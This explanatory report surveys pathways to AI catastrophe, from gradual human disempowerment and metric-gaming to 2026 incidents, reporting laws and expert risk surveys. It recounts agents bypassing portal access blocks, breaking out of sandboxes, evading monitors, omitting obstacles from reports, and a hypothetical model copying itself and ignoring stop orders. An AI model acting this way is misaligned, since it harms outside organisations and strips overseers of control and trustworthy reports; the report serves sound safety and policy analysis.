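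Christiano was not persuaded. He considers an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want to be a standard example of misalignment.

If alignment failure means knowingly acting against the developer's intention, each of them is right about part of the story. An AI that skips meetings because the board told it to is doing what its owners intended. But it is an alignment failure if the AI knows that its factories will use up the oxygen and builds them without telling anyone. The disaster seems to require both competition that the owners cannot escape and AI systems that don't warn them where that competition leads, so fixing either problem might be enough to prevent the disaster.

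Christiano and Critch also disagree about how much a company would gain by neglecting people. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on its human owners. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that company's share will have fallen by only about 30%. But if letting people check its decisions halved the company's growth rate, its share would fall by 99% over the same period. Christiano expects the cost of preserving human values to be very low unless alignment turns out to be hard. Critch agrees that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thinks companies could gain a large advantage by ignoring human values early on.

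### Getting what people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe. Christiano's argument starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. But trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

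AI would make it far easier to pursue measurable goals, and Christiano fears that these would displace what people actually care about. For example, a police force might tell its AI to reduce reported crime. Discouraging complaints might be easier than preventing crime, and either would lower the reported figure.

People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. As society became more complicated, though, they would need AI to choose the measures too, and that AI would itself be pursuing some measurable goal. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. For a while, most people would really be getting richer, and the manipulation would look much like familiar corporate lobbying. Well-informed people could therefore honestly disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, and Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people recognise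 that it has.

Christiano presents this as a result of failing to solve alignment, so it is not a clear case of harm from obedient AI. If the police AI knows that its developer wanted less crime and suppresses complaints anyway, it is misaligned. If it doesn't know that suppressing complaints differs from reducing crime, its error is closer to an honest mistake.

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman doubts that the world could stay in this half-aligned state for long. He expects people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to improve alignment and reverse most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do so, he expects them to lose nearly all control. Christiano agrees that the gradual phase could be short, perhaps around a year before AI systems took over by force. People would have little time to learn from it.

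### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions. People have some control over governments and companies through voting and consumer choice, but they also have influence because these institutions need their work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

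In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people both to make their products and to buy them. If AI did most of the work, people would no longer have much wage income to spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, a country that gets much of its income from a resource such as oil. Such a government needs less from its citizens and can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. An AI-enabled coup would suddenly remove the people who can refuse orders, but ordinary cost-cutting could also remove them over decades without anyone planning to seize power.

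Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, and communities that adopted the worst ones tended to fail, which limited how far those ideologies spread. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would not have that limit.

Companies and governments would have good reasons for each step towards automation. AI workers don't need sleep, and a company can copy one as soon as it has enough computing power. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which gives employers more reason to use AI. People could end up rich but without influence or, in a worse outcome, AI-run companies could outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford food.

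Kulveit and colleagues think governments could protect people's incomes by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but that this remedy could also make people's political position worse. The government would hardly depend on its citizens, who would depend on it for everything.

### Economic and political objections

An economist might reply that people would keep some jobs even if AI could do every job better. As long as computing power was scarce, companies would use it for the most valuable work and pay people to do the rest. But those jobs might not pay enough to live on. If AI could do a day's bookkeeping with $2 worth of computing power, a company that could buy that computing power would have little reason to pay a bookkeeper more than about $2 a day.

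People could also live on shares or pensions, as long as they kept control of what they owned. Kulveit and colleagues mention the argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. This is good evidence that owners can lose influence, but weaker evidence that they would become unable to buy food, since many landowners remained wealthy.

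The political argument can also be challenged. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues, so strong institutions may survive if people build them before the money arrives. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and offices, and a highly automated government might not need people for those jobs.

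Shulman also expects the most powerful governments to intervene if the danger becomes clear. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. This is a good reply to stories in which honest AI advisers can see a disaster coming. It is less convincing if the advisers are unsure, or if each government hopes the others will slow down so that it doesn't have to.

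*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which is a strong assumption. Workers who lost their jobs but still had political power might vote to restrict data centres or tax AI heavily, which could slow progress. But people might not object soon enough if the early effects of automation were pleasant.

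### What people could learn along the way

People trying to learn from gradual disempowerment might struggle to find a failure to study. Chin describes gradual loss of control as many small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe, with no single agent responsible. Leaded petrol also did its damage slowly, but doctors could measure lead in people's blood, whereas there is no agreed way to measure people's influence over their society.

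Some measures would improve before they got worse. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, automation raises wages at first, but they collapse before machines have taken over every task. A government that relied on wages as a warning sign would see them rise for most of the time it had to act. Other countries might even copy the first one to automate because its people seemed to be doing well.

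Understanding the problem would not be enough to fix it, because many people would benefit from AI. Kulveit and colleagues recall that tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence governments and public opinion. AI companies could do the same, with more money and with customers who liked the cheap goods and better services. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to undo such changes, because almost everyone active in the world would want to keep them, and most of those actors would by then be AIs.

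Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators that could reveal a loss of influence earlier. Each could mislead if people relied on it alone.

| Area | Proposed indicators | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI makes; how much AI spends without supervision | A manager may approve every AI decision without reading it |
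| Culture | The share of popular content that AI creates; how common and how close people's relationships with AI are | People may freely prefer AI content and still control what it is about |
| Government | How complex laws are; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; whether elections still change what governments do | Laws also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI |

They also recommend watching how companies turn economic power into political power, for instance by using AI in lobbying. But they don't know where the tipping points are, or how to distinguish AI that helps people do their work from AI that takes away their influence. Any official indicator could also have the problem Christiano describes, since companies and governments would have a reason to improve the number without giving people more control.

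A practical test would be harder to fake. Once a year, a tax office could switch off its AI systems for a week, or its ministers could order a change that those systems had advised against. If staff found the week harder each year, or the change never took effect, the office would have a small, visible failure to learn from while it could still hire and train more people.

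## Do warnings lead to action?

A visible failure protects people only if someone acts on it. AI companies had many visible failures in the second half of 2026, and both companies and governments responded. Some acted within hours, while others took months. Several fixes did not last or did not reach everyone who needed them.

### What OpenAI paused and resumed

OpenAI acted quickly once it realised, on 20 July, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The day before, agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development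 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

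OpenAI's new rules address a mistake in June, when staff let a suspicious run continue. Monitors are now meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

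In September, while OpenAI was still tightening its controls, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, and it closed the several routes to the internet that they found. The models now train without internet access.

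OpenAI's response in September was a large improvement on the roughly two months it had taken to understand the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

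While trying to escape, the agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's programmers had fixed the error in February without knowing it was a security problem, and had not released a new version at the time. Ordinary users therefore stayed exposed for months after the fix was written.

In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

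In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment. But according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These results compare it with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so they don't show how far OpenAI fixed the problem that led it to hold back the earlier update.

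### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic stopped some of its work too. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It has also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

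A longer delay followed in the autumn, when Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining (the stage that gives a model its basic abilities) from November to January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether but argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop it safely.

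Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work and to protect its models better against theft. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei says no incident caused Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic gave up some of its lead without waiting for another failure of its own.

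Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training would have started or when it does start. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading. But the article accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because its share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

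Others think the delay is real but much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right about how hard alignment is, six weeks is hardly enough time to solve it, although it is enough to repair a computer network.

### How long one warning took

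The clearest record of a delay comes from Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when the government's Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information. The agent bypassed the blocks and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and Australian ministers described the impact as minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

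Official emails and text messages, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show how long each step took. The dates below are Australian.

| What happened | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI had recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 29 |
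| The agency's security team saw the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office learned of it | 19 September | 4 |

News reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, say OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency. They count from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email, but the gap was 83 days in either country's time. During that time, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

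OpenAI discovered the breach only when it searched the records of billions of agent runs for misbehaviour. It says it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agency confirmed the flaw within four days, including a weekend, although it had OpenAI's description to work from. OpenAI could have sent an early warning while it continued investigating.

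The warning also went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. A direct call might have saved a day or two. The government has since set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents, and the minister responsible for the portal asked staff to move its data to a better-protected system.

### What the law requires

Three laws set deadlines or duties for reporting such incidents, though New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

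| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed if training used more than 10^25 operations | Serious incidents, such as deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, which use more than 10^26 operations in training | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
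| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice accept firm deadlines under the EU's reporting duty. They have two days to report lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The EU Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, but that duty had not taken effect by the end of 2026.

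California's definition covers alignment failures more broadly than misuse. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report it when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it, even if nobody has been hurt. Misuse counts only once it causes harm on a very large scale, such as a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A company that catches someone planning such an attack would not have to report it under this law.

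California requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, even if the model is dangerous. The EU code is stricter because it lists theft of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches. The three laws are not much use against an arms race or a gradual loss of human influence, because these may not involve a single incident to report or a single developer to blame.

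The laws might not have helped with the Australian portal either. Nobody was hurt, and the reports go to regulators, who would not necessarily have told the Australian agency. The deadlines also start only once a developer knows about an incident. If a law had required OpenAI to tell the agency within 72 hours of recording the breach, the agency would have waited 57 days instead of 83. Finding the breach within a day would have saved more time than the strictest of these deadlines.

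According to UA.News, Amodei has proposed a broader federal law that would make companies report serious incidents publicly and assess risks before they train a model or use it internally. The law could expose more failures inside companies, but Congress would have to pass it first.

### The White House accord

The US government chose voluntary commitments for now. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

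Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The accord specifically asks companies to keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways. If a company does all this well, it could catch failures that its engineers miss or would rather ignore.

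But the accord sets no single testing method and names no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies could therefore all pass audits that differ widely in quality. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The auditors report to the company's own board, so the public may never learn what they find.

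### Using the time before a capability spreads

In staged release, a company gives a new model to a few users first and widens access as it learns more. Helen Toner (2025), an AI policy researcher, explains how this could reduce misuse in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities scarce permanently would be unrealistic and could require intrusive controls. But few people can use a capability when it first appears, so society has time to prepare before it becomes cheap and widely available. She calls this period an adaptation buffer.

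Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how such a buffer can work. According to Fortune (2026), the company first limited the model to trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, then added another 150 organisations in June. Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and that this had probably used up much of its lead of several months.

Some defenders got much less time than others. Kimi K3, the downloadable model that finished the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview, came out in July. That was about five months after Anthropic began holding Mythos back, but only about a month after the last 150 organisations got access to it.

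Governments can also use the buffer to examine models. A draft US order in May would have given officials 90 days to review powerful models before release. Trump delayed signing after industry objected, and the order he later signed allows 30 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports both figures. Thirty days may be long enough to test whether a model can hack but too short to fix every system it could attack.

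Adaptation buffers are much less useful against misalignment, because a misaligned model can do harm before anyone outside the company has it. The agent that broke into the Australian portal was an internal model that no customer had used. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never be released, according to Exame. Keeping those models within the company would limit misuse, but Anthropic said that doing so would not remove the risks.

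### Learning by releasing AI to the public

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable models and using what happens after each release to improve the next. Millions of customers will try things that no tester thinks of. People also get time to adjust their laws and habits, which they would not have if a company kept its models secret for years and then released a very powerful one.

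The main objection is that the public bears the risk of the experiment. In 2025 a US government team found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites for its customers. The team had early access, but later tested the released version. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, the team could impersonate customers on other websites they had logged into. The attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

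In this case friendly testers found the problem, and a criminal who found it first could have robbed some customers but not caused a catastrophe. Iterative deployment is therefore a reasonable way to find ordinary security flaws. But it is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone start an epidemic, because the people harmed might never have used the model and no later fix could undo the deaths.

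Companies can reduce these risks by giving a small group limited access before a wider release. They can also withdraw access if something goes wrong, unless they have published the model's weights. But the people harmed in the incidents of 2026 were often outsiders who had not agreed to any test. Models still under development attacked Hugging Face and the Australian agency, so delaying release would not have protected either organisation.

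### Does misuse get a faster response than misalignment?

A few cases suggest that warnings might lead to action. Anthropic investigated the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 for ten days and warned the victims. OpenAI reported the Australian breach 29 days after recording it. These times are hard to compare because the spies were still attacking, which gave Anthropic more reason to hurry, and the two companies had different procedures.

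Publicity may matter more than the type of failure. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack within days of linking it to its own agents, after the victim had already gone public. The Australian agency didn't learn of its breach until weeks after OpenAI did. Both were alignment failures at the same company, so the type of failure can't explain the difference. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* inquired, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

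Some responses have more than one cause. OpenAI said it slowed down in August because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and because Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The first was an alignment failure, while the second also raised the risk of misuse. Outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI would have paused for either reason alone.

There is too little evidence to say whether warnings about misuse get faster responses. A fair comparison would need many incidents of similar severity, with the dates when each happened, when someone noticed it and when the people at risk received a fix. Companies rarely publish all these dates. The Australian government released them for the Medicare portal only after a senator asked for the documents.

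## How do the pathways combine, and which do researchers think most likely?

Researchers disagree widely about which pathway is most likely to end in catastrophe. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire in August 2020 to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 answered. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be responsible.

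Three of the five named scenarios involved misaligned AI. A single system might quickly take over the world, several might seize power after learning to seek influence by accident during training, or AI systems might pursue easily measured goals until people lost some of their influence over the future. The other two scenarios were a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI, and deliberate misuse outside such a war.

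The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed more than these medians suggest. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios 10% or less each. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

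Adding up the medians would be misleading. Suppose three people each give 60% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 5%, so the medians add up to 15%, although each person gave the three scenarios 70% in total. Similarly, the survey's medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave the three a combined 50%.

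These answers are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT by more than two years. When they answered, about 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate of the likelihood of a takeover by a single AI since their first year in the field.

### Newer estimates

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The table gives their average estimates of the chance that a risk would have a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

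| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are less alarming than they look because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to something like democracy. A cyber attack slightly more than ten times as costly as NotPetya would count even if nobody died. Forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

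The order of the risks is also uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap. The interval for weapons and cyber attacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and the one for competition from 12.0% to 21.6%. Experts gave these estimates only for risks in their own field. When all of them picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most common choice was weapons and cyber attacks, which only 26.8% chose.

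Results also depend on who answers. Clarke and colleagues surveyed people who had chosen to work on AI safety or governance. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that existential risk was not their main concern. But someone can worry most about harm AI is already doing and still think a catastrophe is possible.

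In a report on misuse published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin started from the 2020 survey and rated scenarios in words. He considers war the biggest threat, with moderate plausibility and high severity, because new technologies have often done their worst damage in wars. He finds "decay" more plausible, where failing infrastructure, unrest or misinformation gradually weakens society. But he rates its severity as moderate to low because he sees no obvious path from there to an existential catastrophe unless dangerous weapons also spread.

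### A disaster with no single cause

Barak guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, the cause will be a combination of problems, which he calls a "hot mess". He compares this to the First World War, which became a long global conflict although none of the countries involved intended it to.

In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses and resist new data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models. From then on, only AI companies and national security agencies use the best ones. China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

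The government in this story treats the terrorist attack as a warning and acts on it, but its response increases secrecy and mistrust between the two countries, which makes war more likely. People can therefore correctly recognize the danger of misuse and still respond in a way that makes a different catastrophe more likely.

Barak's guess is hard to test because he describes the hot mess as both "none of the above" and "all of the above", and such a broad category has a good chance of including whatever happens. The same breadth may explain why "other scenarios" had the highest median in 2020.

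### Why the estimates are hard to interpret

Barak's story ends with one country attacking another, so Clarke and colleagues would probably have counted it as war. An expert in the newer study could have counted it under competition or weapons. Martin's categories overlap less, but they separate similar events. He would class a biological attack as war if it happened during an AI-driven war and as decay if terrorists carried it out.

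Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI which helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. They did not ask the experts how likely it was that at least one of the 24 risks would lead to catastrophe. The experts gave each risk at least a 5% chance of doing so, even with practical measures in place. If each chance were exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% if the risks were independent, and 5% if the experts were all imagining the same disaster.

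Respondents may not agree on what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose a nuclear war breaks out in 2050 that a well-aligned AI could have prevented, but nobody has built one. Clarke and colleagues meant respondents to count such a war, because different decisions about AI would have prevented it. One respondent later recalled being unsure whether to count it, and the researchers accepted that they should have explained this.

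### A theft that goes further than the thief wanted

Several pathways can also contribute to the same event. Suppose a company plans to test a new model for eight weeks, but cuts the testing to three weeks because a rival is about to release its own model. The skipped tests would have shown that, during long hacking tasks, the model sometimes copies itself to other computers so that nobody can interrupt it.

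A criminal gang then steals the model's weights through an account that the company had been too busy to secure. The gang removes the safeguards and tells the model to lock one medical supplier's computers until it pays a ransom. The model does so, but also uses the supplier's connections to get into thousands of hospitals. The gang doesn't want this, because most hospitals can't pay and intelligence agencies will now be looking for it. It orders the model to stop, but copies are already running on computers it doesn't control. The number of deaths depends largely on how long the hospitals take to recover.

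Attackers have lost control of programs much simpler than AI systems. The US government blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, but the program also infected the Russian oil company Rosneft.

The stolen model obeys the order to start the attack but then disobeys when told to stop. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that partial alignment could in this way make misuse easier without doing much to prevent an AI takeover.

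Some invented numbers show how much competition could matter. Suppose that if the company takes its time, there is a 10% chance of theft, a 20% chance that the stolen model has a dangerous fault, and a 10% chance that the thief's orders trigger the fault. The chance of all three is 0.2%. If haste raises the chance of theft to 20% and the chance of a fault to 50%, the chance of all three is 1%, five times as high.

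Either perfect security or perfect alignment would remove this whole risk, so experts could reasonably attribute 100% of it to theft and 100% to misalignment. Percentages for different pathways therefore don't have to add up to the total risk, even if every expert agrees about the facts.

Everyone would notice this disaster but could learn the wrong lesson from it. Investigators might assume that the gang had meant to attack the hospitals. The gang would know that the model had disobeyed, but would have no reason to tell anyone. If the company discovered the theft, it might improve its security but leave the alignment fault in every copy its customers used.

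### Does it matter whether a person or an AI is in charge?

Ngo argues that the line between misuse and misalignment matters less as AI systems become agents. A person who misuses an agent gives it an order and leaves it to work alone. From then on, its behaviour may look the same as that of an agent that chose the goal itself. If an AI agent attacked hospitals' computers, for example, the hospitals would have to disconnect them whether a gang or the agent itself was directing the attack.

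Ngo therefore proposes to focus on "misaligned coalitions", which are groups of people and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately. A terrorist group or a company that breaks the law could be one. He thinks outsiders can usually respond the same way whether the people or the AI systems are in charge.

Much of the technical work overlaps. A company needs similar monitoring to catch malicious users and misbehaving models. Researchers looking for backdoors and those looking for scheming are both trying to find rare situations in which a model suddenly acts very differently. A hidden message from one AI that makes another misbehave works much like a jailbreak from a person.

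Ngo thinks that for governments, the size of the coalition can matter more than who leads it. Publishing a model's weights might help terrorists make a biological weapon. But a state that wanted one would have its own AI anyway, so publishing the weights might mainly help others defend themselves.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a reason to keep the categories apart, though they are not replying to Ngo. They argue that pathways can interact without having the same causes or needing the same safeguards. In the hospital example, arresting the gang would not repair the model, and repairing it would not stop another gang from stealing it and attacking hospitals on purpose. Fear of prison might deter that gang, but nobody knows how to deter a misaligned AI that way.

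Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think that the main catastrophic risks depend on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one risk has little reason to reject the others. Ngo's definition also leaves out disasters in which nobody is trying to gain power, such as a war that begins with a false alarm.

His proposal is most useful during an attack, when stopping it matters more than explaining it. Afterwards, people who want to prevent another attack need to know which parts of the first one a person intended.

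### An AI that obeys better may be easier to misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a better-aligned AI is less likely to take power for itself but more useful to a person who wants power. Someone planning a coup needs AI systems that will faithfully follow a long plan, and badly misaligned ones might not.

Whether alignment makes misuse easier depends largely on whose goals the AI serves. An AI aligned with one general could help that general dominate everyone else. There would be no outsiders to sacrifice if the AI were aligned with everybody whose interests matter morally, but a general who wanted to seize power would not choose such an AI.

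Today's alignment methods can also help malicious users. Developers use human feedback to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. If a jailbreak gets past the harmlessness training, the attacker benefits from the model's helpfulness and honesty.

Representation engineering, which alters a model's behaviour by changing patterns inside it, can make the model either more honest or more deceptive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point to constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback used in training with feedback from another AI. Its developers acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

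The conflict is therefore greatest when the people who might misuse a model also control its training, such as company leaders, governments or people who steal the model. Training a model to be harmless may stop an ordinary customer from misusing it, but these people can train the harmlessness out and keep the model obedient.

Some forms of alignment might reduce both dangers. Developers could give an AI goals with clear limits, such as keeping one warehouse stocked this month. Such an AI would have less reason to seek power than one told to make as much money as possible, and would be no more useful to a plotter. Developers could also build an AI whose goals match its operators' goals today but do not change when the operators change their minds. A plotter would find it harder to redirect this AI, but honest operators would also find it harder to correct if they discovered they had given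 it the wrong goal.

Alignment research can still reduce the total risk even if it makes misuse more likely. Suppose it cut the chance of an AI takeover from 4% to 1% and raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 2%. The total would fall from 5% to 3%. If the chance of misuse rose to 5% instead, the total would rise to 6%. Nobody knows the real numbers, which is a good reason to improve safeguards and oversight along with alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider good governance especially important, as well as better resistance to attacks and controls that limit what an AI can do.

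### Restricting AI or spreading it widely

When a company restricts access to a powerful model, many attackers can't use it, but the people who still have access gain more power over everyone else. Barak thinks neither restricting the whole model nor leaving it unrestricted is likely to work well, and he prefers narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. For example, a company could refuse detailed help with dangerous viruses and let everyone use the model for other tasks.

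Barak also argues that failures are easier to miss when only companies and security agencies use a model. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal partly supports this, because an internal OpenAI model caused it and the portal's operators learned of it only months later. But releasing the model widely would also have given it to attackers, so more scrutiny is not always worth the risk.

Surveillance involves a similar conflict. Martin describes a future in which governments really need more surveillance to stop people from building dangerous weapons with AI, then gradually use it to control everyone. Barak would use AI monitors here too, to read customers' conversations that no person could see. This would protect customers from curious employees, but whoever decided what the monitors report could still abuse that power.

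Even a pause in AI development could have unwanted effects. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling old ones, they might compete harder for customers before training resumed. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers, and checking compliance might require intrusive inspections. Barak still thinks governments should consider a verifiable pause. He notes that the proposal *AI 2040 Plan A* combines control over AI development with complete openness about research and wide access to AI.

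The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted also expected concentrated power to be hard to prevent. One called it perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to benefit from it. A company deciding who may use its model therefore has a conflict of interest, even if its safety concerns are sincere.

### Measures that help on several pathways

Since researchers cannot say which pathway is most likely, measures that reduce several risks at once are especially valuable. Saeri and colleagues point out that people can use the same model for cyber attacks, disinformation and weapons, so protections built into it can reduce all three risks.

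| Measure | Dangers it could reduce | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Theft, misuse, an AI copying itself out of the company | Keeps the best models in fewer hands |
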